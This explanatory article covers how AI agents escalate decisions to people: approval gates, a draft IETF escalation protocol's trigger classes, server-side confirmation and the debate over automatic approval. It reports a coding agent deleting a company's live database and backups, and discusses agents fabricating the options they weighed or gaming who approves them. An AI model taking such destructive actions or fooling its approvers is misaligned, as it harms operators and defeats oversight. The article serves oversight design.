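# When AI agents must ask a person: escalation triggers, recorded reasons and automatic approval

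## How an agent hands a decision to a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as those for running commands, sending messages or making payments. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes a loop in which the model receives the current state, decides on an action, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. The agent repeats this loop until it finishes the task or something stops it.

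A language model by itself only produces text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "run shell command", and gives its inputs. Separate software, often called the harness, reads the call and executes it. Developers can add an approval gate before the execution step, which holds the action until a person or software permits it. Escalation means handing that decision to a person while the action waits.

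Most tool calls, such as reading a file or running a test, do no lasting harm and don't need a person's decision. But the same agent may also be able to delete data, move money or publish something private. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, so testing before release leaves gaps. Checking only the finished output also misses errors. Some actions therefore need a judgement while the agent is running.

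In April 2026, with no gate in place, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder said all the volume-level backups were deleted too, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because the cloud provider, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups with no confirmation step, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

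### One request, from hold to resumption

Suppose a company tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists what is taking up room and finds a large storage volume that no running program is using. It proposes to delete the volume, which holds the company's backups.

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes in unusual detail what should happen next. It is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. The draft is not a standard, but it makes explicit several choices that simpler designs leave vague.

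In Sato's design, a controller outside the agent enforces the hold, and the agent cannot opt out. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to decide on every deletion of a storage volume. When the agent tries to delete one, the controller matches the call to the policy and the session enters a pending state. While the session is pending, the controller rejects every call that would change anything, whatever permissions the agent holds. The agent can still read the system's state and plan.

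The controller then builds a request containing the agent's goal, its proposed action, its declared confidence, the reason for the hold, and an ordered list of people who may decide, with a time limit for each. If the request offers options, there can be at most five, in random or alphabetical order, and each must indicate whether the person could undo the result. Sato also restricts the wording, allowing "This action will delete the booking record" but not the same sentence with "unfortunately" in it. In the disk-space case, "Delete unused volume" and "permanently delete the volume with the nightly backups" describe the same call, but an engineer would probably answer them differently.

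The request goes to the first person on the list, here the engineer on call. If delivery fails, the controller immediately sends it to the next person. If the engineer receives the request but doesn't answer in time, the controller is usually set to send it to the next person as well. If the list runs out, everything stays suspended by default.

The engineer has five possible answers:

- approve the deletion;
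- approve it with a condition, for instance that a second copy of the backups exists elsewhere;
- redirect the agent to something else, such as clearing old log files;
- terminate the session, which also revokes the agent's authority to act;
- defer, which buys more time and is open to each person only once.

A sixth answer, granting more resources, applies only when an agent is running out of budget. The person can give a plain "no" only to certain clarification and confirmation requests, so an engineer who wants the volume left alone would have to redirect the agent or shut it down. Commercial tools tend to be simpler. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a proposed action.

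The controller then logs who decided, when they decided, what kind of decision it was and which session it concerned. The engineer also signs the decision cryptographically. That signature covers the request's identification number, the engineer's identity, the decision and the time, but not the action itself. The details of the action are in the request, which the controller signs. Anyone who later wants to show that this engineer authorised the deletion of this volume therefore has to check both signatures.

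After the engineer approves the deletion, the controller checks it against the company's policy before running it. If the policy forbids the deletion, the approval doesn't override it. Sato insists on separating the person's judgement of whether an action is appropriate in context from the policy check of whether it is permitted. If the policy permits the deletion, the agent deletes the volume and resumes its task. If the engineer chooses to redirect instead, the agent has to declare its new action before the controller will run it, and if the engineer chooses to terminate, the agent does nothing more.

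Products on the market do less than this, but they have the same basic structure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found that the major agent platforms had independently arrived at a shared procedure, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Their report had more than 100 contributors and followed a meeting on AI safety research in Singapore.

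### Approving, watching and reviewing

The most direct way for a person to control an agent is to approve each action, but this is tedious. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this default was safe, but developers could not start a large task and walk away.

Approving a plan takes less effort from the person. The agent lists its intended steps, the person agrees or objects, and the work then goes ahead with few or no further questions. But a plan is vaguer than an action. A plan for freeing disk space might sensibly include "Remove unused volumes" without showing that one of those volumes holds the backups. The agent itself may not discover this until later, if at all. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan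 as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A person can also let the agent run, watch it, and step in to pause, redirect or stop it. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. Watching suits slow work with visible warning signs. It would have been of little use to PocketOS because the deletion took nine seconds.

Reviewing afterwards means the agent acts and a person then inspects the results, often in batches. Programmers already work this way when they review a colleague's finished changes before merging them. It works as long as someone can undo the action, which is why Bengio and colleagues discuss rollback tools, including a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse as a unit. Whether a deletion can safely be reviewed afterwards depends more on the storage provider than on the agent.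 Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company then applied its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours more widely. With that delay, a reviewer who notices the missing backup volume the next morning can still recover it.

Most deployments combine these approaches. Zhou and colleagues describe a common combination in which the agent runs freely under normal conditions but stops for human input on specific risk signals, such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data. The operator can set how much freedom the agent has separately for each task and tool.

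### Four ways past the gate

An action can also pass the gate without a person judging it. This is automatic approval, and it has four routes:

- A standing rule permits a whole kind of action in advance, as when a user clicks "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- A timeout turns silence into consent, which Sato allows for some minor triggers and prohibits for anything the operator has classed as high-value.
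- A software reviewer, meaning an AI model or classifier, approves or blocks each action in place of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode.
- A mode that skips all checks lets every call run, and Anthropic warns developers against using its version outside isolated environments.

These routes can still involve some human judgement, but only indirectly. A developer who allows deletions inside a folder for temporary files has considered that kind of action, though not any particular deletion. This judgement is worth more when the rule is narrow. A Python program can delete a backup volume as easily as a shell command can, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats rules that allow any Python command as practically equivalent to allowing everything.

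### Being asked and judging

Sending a request to a person doesn't guarantee that they will use their judgement. They may rubber-stamp it, which means approving it without examining it. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. A different problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

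Fatigue and trust in the agent can both lead an engineer to approve the same request. One engineer approves the backup request unread because it is the fortieth of the afternoon. Another reads it carefully but accepts the agent's description, "unused volume", without looking at the backup schedule open in the next window. Sending fewer requests might help the tired engineer, but it would do little for the trusting one, who needs a reason to look at the schedule.

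A log can show whether the system asked a person to approve an action, and the signatures in Sato's design let it show this quite rigorously. It is much harder to tell whether the person judged the action, because a careful approval and a careless one leave the same entry.

Sato tries to infer from approvers' behaviour whether they are exercising judgement. In one example, a purchasing agent sends an approver 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. After the fortieth approval, the controller detects that the time per decision has dropped from 45 seconds to under three, blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute rest. This is a reasonable alarm, but speed is an imperfect sign of inattention, because an expert can recognise a harmless command in two seconds and a distracted person can leave a request open for a minute without taking it in. Written reasons don't solve the problem either,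 since under the draft the controller checks that the required fields are present and leaves people to judge the quality of the reasoning. Sato defers the distinction between "genuine and nominal oversight" to a future document.

### The dispute over automatic approval

Both sides of the argument accept that people often approve without judging. They disagree about what to do next.

One view is that automatic approval removes oversight altogether. Much of the reasoning for it comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who write about the design of agents in general. They argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that people who seldom need to intervene lose the ability to do it well. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs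 a human. On this account, an engineer who hasn't looked at the agent's work for a month is poorly prepared to judge whether it should delete a volume, and a software reviewer that handles everything else makes the problem worse.

To strengthen human review, they suggest that reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or look at related actions as a batch. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and rotate reviewers before they tire. Automated checks would only supplement human review, for properties that need no judgement.

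Mitchell and colleagues also respond to three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, which is a heavier mental load. The second is that better explanations may help. They partly agree, but note that people rarely engage with the details, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which they say nobody has demonstrated yet.

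The opposing view is that routine prompts had already made human approval meaningless, so replacing it loses little and may gain a lot. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that its software reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Cat Wu of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that for the main categories of risk the dangers under auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". Bengio and colleagues also argue that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people cannot approve each one, and should decide at defined points according to risk and reversibility.

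The 97% approval rate is limited evidence of careless review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 prompts if 97 were harmless, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which is more informative because it suggests that they do object when a question seems worth their time. That comparison is loose, though, because people also reject plans when they want a different design, not only when they see a danger. The experiment is better evidence because both kinds of reviewer saw the same dangerous commands, although Anthropic commissioned it and has a product to promote.

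Part of the disagreement is about what oversight is for. If its purpose is to stop harmful actions, then reviewers should be judged by their catch rate, the share of harmful actions they block, and software may well do better than people. If oversight also requires a person who understands what the agent is doing and can take over, a high catch rate isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that when AI developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

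The two sides agree more about the backup volume than about most things, since both would want the request to delete it to reach the engineer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and deleting a company's backups surely counts as one. It is less clear whether the engineer will read the request more carefully after a day of approving small requests or after a day of approving none.

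## What makes an agent stop: trigger classes in published designs

A trigger class is a defined kind of situation that starts an escalation to a person, such as an irreversible action or an exhausted budget. Software outside the agent fires a structural trigger when it observes a given condition, whatever the agent reports. A self-declared trigger fires when the agent reports that it is unsure or that the task is beyond its ability. Published designs differ in which situations they cover and how much they rely on the agent to recognise them.

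Sato's draft, which is the source of the hold-and-resume procedure in the disk-space example, contains ten trigger classes. Tom Sato works at MyAuberge, a Japanese company that runs a booking system. Version 07 of the draft is dated 5 September 2026 and expires in March 2027, and the IETF has not adopted it. Sato mentions a reference implementation but doesn't link to one. A related draft by Sato outlines implementations for bookings and disaster response, but these are also Sato's own. There is no public evidence that anyone else uses the design.

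The text is also unsettled. Version 05 had placeholders instead of the rules on holds, decisions and timeouts, and Sato restored the rules in version 06. Version 07 still leaves open whether a plain "deny" should count as a separate decision. The draft is therefore more useful as a list of situations worth stopping for than as a specification to build from.

### The ten trigger classes

Version 07 keeps the ten trigger classes from version 04, published in June 2026, but describes them more briefly. In version 04, Sato also limits what the person may decide, depending on which trigger fired.

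| Trigger class | What fires it | Decisions open to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | A company rule sends the action to a person | Approve, approve with a condition, redirect, terminate, defer |
| 2. Agent's doubt | The agent declares that it needs a person | The same five |
| 3. Threshold | A monitored state, quantity or pattern of events reaches a set point | The same five |
| 4. Invalid mission | Someone has suspended or abandoned the larger task, or it has failed | Terminate, defer, redirect to clean-up work |
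| 5. Conflicting laws | The controller finds no action that satisfies every applicable law | Terminate, defer, redirect |
| 6. Absolute harm | The agent comes across evidence of an extreme harm | Terminate, redirect to reporting it |
| 7. Illegality | The agent comes across evidence of a legal violation | Terminate or redirect; approve further monitoring if the evidence is weak |
| 8. Budget too small | The estimated cost exceeds what is left | Approve part of the task, add resources, defer, cancel |
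| 9. Budget running low | Spending reaches a warning level, by default 80% | Approve up to a stopping point, add resources, defer, terminate |
| 10. Budget exhausted | Nothing is left | Add resources, defer, terminate |

The most direct trigger is a policy rule. Sato uses Cedar, an Amazon Web Services policy language whose rules permit or forbid an action, and adds a third result, asking a person. In one of Sato's examples, an agent needs to reroute network traffic during unexpected congestion. The change would breach a service guarantee to a premium customer and oblige the operator to notify a regulator, so a policy sends the change to the duty engineer. The engineer approves it for other customers' traffic until the operator has notified the regulator.

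A rule covering every deletion of a storage volume would also stop the agent in the disk-space example, but a policy covers only what its writer thought of. Suppose the agent instead sets backups to expire after zero days. The storage system then deletes the backups itself, and the agent never makes a call to delete a volume.

A threshold can catch some of these cases because it monitors the company's systems as well as the agent's requests. For example, the company might set a threshold at one remaining backup copy. The controller checks thresholds after each event enters the log, so this one would fire when only one copy was left, in time to protect it. In version 04, the company can also set a threshold to notify someone without holding anything.

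The agent can report its own doubt in the declaration of intent that accompanies each action, which includes its goal, the requested action and its confidence. If the agent marks human judgement as required, the controller holds the action even when policy permits it. Sato treats this as expected behaviour, not a failure. That seems sensible, because developers who count every question as a failure will end up with agents that don't ask.

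The controller also fires this trigger by itself when the agent attempts something other than what it declared. It would therefore stop an agent that declares it will clear old log files and then tries to delete the volume. It would not stop an agent that has mistaken the backups for unused data, because that agent's action matches its declaration.

### Cancelled tasks, conflicting laws and observed harm

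An agent can keep working after the reason for its work has gone, which Sato calls "ghost execution". For example, it might ask to delete data to free disk space for a migration that the company has since cancelled. The request goes to the people responsible for the overall mission. They can't approve the deletion, because it no longer serves a legitimate task. They can only end the session, postpone the decision or have the agent clean up.

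Conflicting laws also rule out a simple approval. One country may require the company to keep the records on the backup volume for years while another requires it to erase some of them now. In Sato's example, an agent concludes that no single contract amendment would satisfy two sets of requirements, and the company's lawyer directs it to one that does. The example makes more sense if the trigger means that the agent couldn't find a lawful option, which is a good reason to ask a lawyer. If the trigger means that no lawful option exists, the example contradicts itself, because the lawyer finds one.

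Sato's triggers for harm and illegality apply to things the agent finds in data it is allowed to read, from fraud and money laundering to child sexual abuse material and signs of genocide. If someone asks the agent to do something prohibited, other parts of the system refuse without involving this procedure. If the agent finds an absolute harm, the session must end whatever the person decides, and any further work starts in a new session limited to preserving evidence and notifying the authorities.

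Sato grades evidence of illegality as suspicious, probable or evident. Suspicious evidence goes to a compliance officer, and the session can continue. Probable evidence also goes to a lawyer, and the controller suspends related sessions that are carrying out transactions. The controller must suspend the session that found the violation only if the violation is evident. If the law sets a reporting deadline, the controller starts a countdown. If nobody acts in time, it escalates outside the company where the relevant rule provides for this.

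Under this grading, the agent in the disk-space example could delete evidence unless another trigger stops it. Suppose it looks through the volume before deleting it and finds two different sets of accounts for the same year. That is suspicious but not conclusive, so the compliance officer gets a message and the agent may carry on with the deletion.

### Running out of budget

The budget triggers are the most fully developed. Sato gives the example of an agent asked to research a subject, write a report and email it to a list of clients. The whole job needs an estimated 95,000 tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure a model's use, and only 45,000 are left. The research alone takes 40,000, and the research and report together take 60,000. The controller tells the person this before the agent starts and recommends stopping after the research. The person can also pay for more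 tokens or wait seven hours for the budget to reset.

Once work is under way, Sato's controller asks the person what to do when 80% of the budget has been used. Meanwhile, it lets the agent continue to its next declared stopping point, because halting in the middle of a step can leave a mess. At 100%, the agent stops immediately, even in the middle of a step.

Budgets are a reasonable defence against an agent that keeps repeating the same failing step. They do very little to protect the backups, because an agent can delete a volume with one short call.

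### Why high confidence doesn't cancel a stop

Sato's classes 6 to 10 cover observed harm, observed illegality and the three budget conditions. Sato forbids developers from making these triggers depend on the agent's confidence. For example, a budget warning that fires only when the agent also reports low confidence would break this rule.

Sato argues in version 04 that an agent may fail to report doubt exactly when a person is most needed. Its stated confidence may not match how often it is right, or the situation may be unlike anything in its training. Someone may have manipulated it through its instructions, or a developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to sound confident. The controller can't see inside the agent and has only its declaration, so Sato designs these triggers not to depend on the agent's doubts.

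When a structural trigger fires and the agent has signalled no doubt, the controller records a discrepancy. This happens, for example, when the agent declares 97% confidence that it should delete the volume but the company's policy stops it. The log entry identifies the hold, the trigger class and the agent's declaration. It also records the declared confidence, urgency and mode of reasoning, a short explanation and the time. The entry doesn't create a second hold. A run of such entries should lead to a review of the agent's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), but Sato doesn't specify how many entries that takes.

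A raw count of discrepancies would be hard to interpret. If the company requires approval for every volume deletion, an agent that is rightly certain a volume is empty produces a discrepancy each time. An agent can also run out of budget while being correct about its next step. Comparing the entries with what people then decided would be more informative. An engineer's refusal of a confident request is much better evidence about the agent's calibration than an approval, particularly if engineers approved requests without reading them carefully.

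The rule also works better for budgets than for harm. A counter can measure spending without the agent's help, but recognising fraud in a folder of invoices takes interpretation, and in version 04 the agent's own session does the observing. If the model doesn't recognise the fraud, the trigger has no observation to act on, so ignoring the model's confidence doesn't help. How the controller should match a pattern of evidence to a grade is still an open issue in Sato's version 07.

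Since version 05, Sato has required the controller to ask for clarification when an agent reports confidence below a set level for a consequential action, and to warn the person when the agent declares that a task is outside its training. An agent's reported confidence can therefore add a stop but can't remove a protected one. That seems right, because an agent that reports doubt probably has a reason, while one that reports no doubt may have missed the problem.

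### What is frozen and what the engineer sees

The ban on changes during a hold applies before the controller consults the policy. The agent can still read the event log, its available actions and the status of the hold. Sato bars the agent from seeing the list of people who may decide, so the status it receives would presumably have to omit their names. A manipulative agent that knew the names could, for instance, wait out a strict approver to reach a lenient one.

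Each object can have only one hold at a time. If a threshold fires while the engineer is considering the deletion, the controller adds the new information to the existing request and resends it without restarting the clock. If the company abandons the migration in the meantime, the controller ends the session and cancels the outstanding notifications. Holds on different objects are independent, so a question about one server needn't stop work on another.

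The request includes the goal, the proposed action, the declared confidence, the object's current state, the actions that approval would make possible and a summary of the agent's track record. It may also indicate whether the larger mission is still active. The controller removes personal data that the decision doesn't need. If the agent has described an option's consequences in loaded language, the controller replaces the description with its own and logs both.

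These are good precautions against a slanted request, but the request can still omit information the engineer needs. None of the required fields covers what else depends on the volume. If the company's records list it only as "unattached, two terabytes", the engineer can receive a neutral, signed request with every field filled in and no mention of backups. Sato's general rule against withholding relevant information from the person deciding doesn't prevent this, because a controller can only pass on what somebody has recorded.

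Policy requests can go to whoever is responsible for the object, but reports of observed harm must reach the most senior person on the list. Each person gets at least 60 seconds to respond. By default, the controller sends a reminder after five minutes of silence, and it sends at most three before treating the person as unavailable. It then has 30 seconds to notify the next person.

With three people on the list and 15 minutes each, an unanswered request takes 45 minutes to expire, and each person can extend their own turn once by up to 15 minutes. By then, a disk that was nearly full at the start may well have filled up and taken the server down.

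### What an approval can do

The person's six possible decisions have different effects. If they approve the deletion on a condition, such as that a second copy exists, the condition becomes an extra fact in the policy check. If they redirect the agent and policy forbids the alternative too, they can choose again without a new request. If they terminate the agent, the system withdraws its authority everywhere before confirming the decision. If this was the only session working on the mission, the system also starts revoking the mission's authority. The controller checks a promise of extra resources against an external payment or authorisation record. It also refuses any answer to a request that is no longer pending, so nobody can reuse an old approval.

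An approval can't override a policy that forbids the action, but it can meet a condition written into the policy. Sato's sample booking policy in version 04, for example, forbids the agent from finalising a booking without human approval. Once a person approves, that prohibition no longer applies, but any others still do. In the disk-space example, the engineer's approval would satisfy a rule to ask before deleting a volume, but it would not lift a rule against ever deleting the last backup.

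There is a good case for this separation. The engineer on call knows the server and can judge whether the deletion makes sense today, but has no authority to waive a retention rule that the legal department wrote. The separation also limits the damage when an approver is tired or deceived, or when someone has stolen their account. The main argument against it is that policies contain mistakes. If a badly written rule blocks an urgent repair, the person who understands the emergency can't approve the repair until somebody changes the rule. A company adopting this design would need a fast way to change rules, with its own safeguards.

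The protection is weaker when several triggers fire together. In version 04, the controller checks the trigger classes in numerical order and stops at the first match. If company policy requires approval for the deletion, and the deletion also raises a conflict between two countries' laws, the engineer would receive an ordinary policy request. They could approve it, although the legal conflict alone would have ruled approval out. Version 07 drops this rule but sets no other order of priority.

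Refusing takes more work than approving because most triggers have no plain "no" option. Redirecting the agent means thinking of an alternative, and Sato requires a written safety reason for ending the session. Approving usually requires nothing more, so someone who is in a hurry and only mildly worried has an incentive to approve.

### Shorter rules

A company could use a simpler rule that sends an action to a person if the agent's confidence is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the budget has run out. This rule is easy to explain and build. In the disk-space example, the agent is confident and has spent almost nothing, so the rule would send the action to a person only if it is irreversible.

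Irreversibility is hard to determine. Whether a deleted volume can be recovered, for example, depends on whether the storage provider delays deletions, so a single label for "delete volume" in the agent's settings will be wrong for some providers. The three conditions also miss cancelled tasks, legal conflicts, and reversible actions that do damage before anyone reverses them, such as taking a shop offline for an afternoon.

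Sato's draft contains all three conditions and adds others. It can require a person to confirm an irreversible action. After more than three retries of the same action, the controller also asks a person and shows them how each attempt went. This retry condition would be worth adding to any short rule, because software can easily count repeated failures and an agent that keeps failing may start looking for a way around the obstacle.

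Another approach sorts actions into risk levels. An agent might read freely, log changes that someone can undo, and wait for a person before making expensive or permanent changes. This directs human attention to higher-stakes actions, but the level usually depends on the type of action, not the particular case. Deleting an empty test volume and deleting the company's only backups could therefore get the same risk level.

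Sato's top risk level is broad. It requires human review of every action in medicine, aviation or nuclear operations, and companies can add fields to this list but can't remove these three. Aviation includes crew scheduling, so the rule, read literally, would require an agent to get approval from the most senior list of approvers, with a written reason, to swap two flight attendants' shifts.

Toolkits such as LangChain provide a way to pause an agent but leave the choice of trigger to the developer, who can name the tools that need approval. This works well when each tool does one thing, but badly for a general tool such as a command line, which can both list files and delete them. The developer then has to require approval for every command, require it for none, or write extra code that examines each command before it runs.

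### Putting the trigger in the receiving server

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), another draft submitted to the IETF, puts the trigger in the server that receives the agent's request. Its authors work at the technology companies Five9, Bitwave and Cisco. The design is meant to prevent errors such as a travel agent program misreading a long conversation and booking business class for a customer who wanted a cheap seat.

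In one published design, the airline's server recognises that a booking request comes from an AI agent and checks it against rules the airline or the customer set in advance, such as requiring confirmation for any flight over $100. If a rule applies, the server replies that it has received the request but not yet completed it. The customer's browser then opens a confirmation page, where the customer logs in and sees the flight number, date and price. The customer accepts or rejects the booking, the confirmation service signs any acceptance, and the agent collects the result from the airline.

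In Rosenberg and colleagues' description of CHEQ, the agent tries to make the booking, and the server's rules determine whether a person has to confirm it. They also require that the protocol not depend on the language model at all. CHEQ's trigger is therefore structural, although Sato describes CHEQ as a system in which the agent chooses whether to ask. Sato's policy trigger is also structural, and the important difference between the two triggers is where they are located.

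The receiving server is a good place for a rule that protects backups. In the PocketOS case, a rule at Railway, the cloud provider, would have held the deletion for confirmation regardless of which agent requested it or how the customer had configured that agent. The details on the confirmation page would also have come from Railway rather than from an agent that had misunderstood what it was deleting. Railway could know that the backups were on the same volume as the data being deleted.

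CHEQ can also keep information from the agent. For example, the agent can ask a bank to start a transfer without knowing the account numbers or the amount, which the customer enters directly on the bank's page. Because the model never receives the account numbers, it can't leak or garble them.

CHEQ protects only the services that adopt it. Each service receives a single request without the larger task behind it, so it can't detect that a mission has ended or a budget has run out. The person can accept or reject the request but can't attach a condition, and nothing stops the agent from making other changes while it waits. The server also has to identify which requests come from agents. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest using the client's identity, its network address or a special account, but an agent working on a developer's laptop with the developer's credentials could look exactly like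 the developer.

Rosenberg and colleagues' CHEQ draft is also unfinished. The sections on message formats contain only a note that details are "to be filled in", and the draft expired in April 2026 without a successor. Sato suggests that CHEQ could deliver requests from Sato's own design to people. The two designs would work together reasonably well, with the company's controller monitoring the whole task and the provider's server protecting the volume.

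### The cost of stopping too often

Every trigger that stops a harmful action also stops some harmless ones, and waiting can itself do harm. In Sato's network example, all routing changes to the affected segment halt while the duty engineer reads the request, so the congestion continues. The hold protects one customer's guarantee but delays service for everybody waiting for the agent to restore it. Whoever writes the rule should be aware of this trade-off, which may be the right one to make.

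Holds can also be exploited by an attacker, since anyone who can set off a trigger can freeze the object for as long as the hold lasts. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often one agent session can declare doubt, but does not give a number. For actions that differ from the agent's declared intent, the limit is five separate requests in any ten minutes, after which the controller combines further requests into a single review. It is less clear what should happen when an honest declaration of doubt exceeds the session's limit. Letting the action through would defeat the purpose, and holding it without telling anyone would leave the work blocked.

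An attacker could also sideline an approver just before an important decision by sending a stream of trivial requests to trigger Sato's compulsory rest for hasty approvers. As defences, Sato requires a second person to be available to take over, and the controller raises an alert instead of imposing the rest if more than 40% of the recent requests behind the fatigue came from one agent session. But a single busy agent can tire someone out without any attack. In Sato's purchasing example, all the requests come from one agent, so the 40% test could cancel the rest that the example is meant to illustrate.

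The more ordinary risk is that people get tired of the interruptions and remove them. An engineer who has approved 30 harmless deletions of test volumes has a good reason to ask for a standing rule that permits volume deletions. A narrow rule, limited to volumes created for testing in the past week, would remove most of the interruptions and still make the agent ask before deleting backups. A rule for all volumes is quicker to write and would work just as well on most days, but it would also let the agent delete backups without asking.

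## What reasons should be recorded with each decision

An engineer needs to know why a rule about deleting volumes was written before relaxing it. A useful record of an escalated decision includes three reasons: why the policy requires asking a person, why the agent proposed the action, and why the person approved, changed or refused it, which is called the decision rationale. In the disk-space example, the company wrote its rule because a volume may hold the only copy of something. The agent wants to delete this volume because the server is nearly full. The engineer might allow it because a second copy of the backups exists.

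It is easy to confuse the reason an agent had to ask, its reason for proposing the action and the reviewer's reason for approving it. An engineer who approves a deletion and writes "policy requires approval" has explained why the agent had to ask, but not why they approved. An engineer who writes "frees two terabytes" has only repeated the agent's reason. Recording the three separately also helps after an accident, because a bad rule, a misinformed agent and a careless reviewer each need a different fix.

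### Why the policy asked for a person

In version 04 of the draft, Sato gives the policy's record six fields. The first three are an identifier, a written reason and a class (regulation, contract, operational risk, safety, other law or internal policy). The fourth cites the provision, and is required when the rule is based on a regulation or contract. The last two are a review date and a flag that the controller sets once that date has passed. The controller does not load a policy that sends actions to a person unless this record exists, so nobody can add an approval step without giving some reason.

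The review date is a good idea because circumstances change. A company might drop its rule about volumes once its storage provider starts delaying deletions by 48 hours. If the date passes without a review, the controller raises an alert with each request but keeps asking a person. That seems right, because following an outdated rule only wastes some time, but the company could lose its backups if the rule expired without anyone noticing.

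The design is weak in how it delivers the reason to the engineer. The request only has to include the record's identifier. The engineer can look up the rest, but someone handling dozens of requests in an afternoon is unlikely to do so. Sato also omits the name of the person who registered the reason from the request, so an engineer who doubts the rule doesn't know whom to ask. A company adopting this design would do better to show the written reason and a contact on the approval screen.

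*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that also identifies the version of the rule in force when an officer decided. This is worth copying because, without it, an auditor could judge Monday's approval against a deletion rule that someone narrowed on Tuesday.

### Why the agent wants to act

Sato's request summarises the agent's declaration in five fields, none of which is for evidence: its goal, the type of reasoning, its confidence, the action it wants to take and the larger mission. The engineer may therefore see that the agent wants to free disk space by deleting a volume and is 97% confident, but not see its mistake, which was to infer that the volume is unused because no running program has it open. Sato also sensibly leaves the full declaration out of the request to protect personal data, so it is more important that the summary includes the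 agent's evidence.

The engineer gets a fuller account when the agent departs from its declared plan, for example by trying to delete the volume after declaring that it would clear old log files. The controller then builds a divergence record with these fields:

- the action the agent declared;
- the action it attempted;
- the type of divergence, such as a mismatch or a switch to a backup plan;
- the agent's reason for the change, which is optional;
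- the options it considered and which one it selected, with an optional reason for rejecting each of the others;
- the chain of earlier declarations that led to this point.

The company can let the agent keep clearing logs while the engineer reads this. The first two fields are probably the most useful, because the controller can compare what the agent declared with the call it attempts. The list of options comes only from the agent, and Sato recognises that an agent may list options it never considered, or invent reasons for rejecting them, so that a person approves what only looks like careful deliberation.

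Sato's defences would not detect a false account of how the agent weighed its options, because they address other kinds of falsification. The controller checks that the earlier declarations are in the event log, and sends the request to the most senior person if they are not. It stores the record before anyone sees it, so that later changes can be detected, and raises an alert if the agent claims a backup plan that it did not declare in advance.

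### Why the person decided as they did

The decision record has four fields: a class, a written explanation, a safety basis and an optional reference, such as an incident number or a contract clause. The eight classes include regulatory compliance, safety assessment, operational judgement and insufficient context. "Insufficient context" is more informative than "operational judgement", which fits almost any decision about a server. A company that often sees "insufficient context" knows that its requests leave out information.

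Suppose the engineer approves the deletion only if a second copy of the backups exists. The table shows how the main fields might look in a useful set of records and in an uninformative one.

| Field | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: class | Operational risk | Internal policy |
| Policy: reason | A volume may hold the only copy of our data, and our provider deletes volumes at once | Deletions need approval |
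| Policy: review date | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2099 |
| Agent: goal | Free two terabytes before tonight's update; volume looks unused because no running program has it open | Free disk space |
| Agent: action | Delete volume backup-02 | Delete unused volume |
| Agent: confidence | 97% | 97% |
| Person: class | Operational judgement | Operational judgement |
| Person: explanation | This volume holds the nightly backups. The copy at our second site is complete up to last night, and I restored a file from it at 14:10 | Reviewed and approved |
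| Person: reference | Ticket for the restore test | None |

A controller that followed Sato's rules would accept either column. The safety basis stays blank in both, since the engineer isn't ending the session.

In the useful explanation, the engineer states a fact and where and when they checked it, so a colleague can repeat the check. If the second copy later turns out to be corrupt, the company knows that restoring one file was too weak a test. If the engineer writes only "Reviewed and approved", an investigator can't tell what they checked, even if they did the same restore. Adding a field for what the person checked would probably get better answers than a general request for reasoning.

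Sato makes decision records permanent once the controller has stored them. This stops people from improving their recorded reasons after an accident, when it is clear what they should have looked at.

### Who has to give a reason

Sato requires a decision record only for ending a session and for approvals in medicine, aviation or nuclear operations. In other fields, Sato recommends a record for approvals with conditions and makes it optional for ordinary approvals. In one medical example, before an agent advances a patient's chemotherapy to the next cycle, the oncologist reviews the laboratory results, approves within a certain time window and records the clinical reasoning.

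The rules therefore require the least explanation where rubber-stamping is easiest. Ending a session takes more work than approving a request, but simply refusing one may not. If the company has marked volume deletion as irreversible and requires confirmation, the engineer can answer "no" without giving a reason. This is quick, but it leaves no explanation for the agent or for the next engineer who gets the same request.

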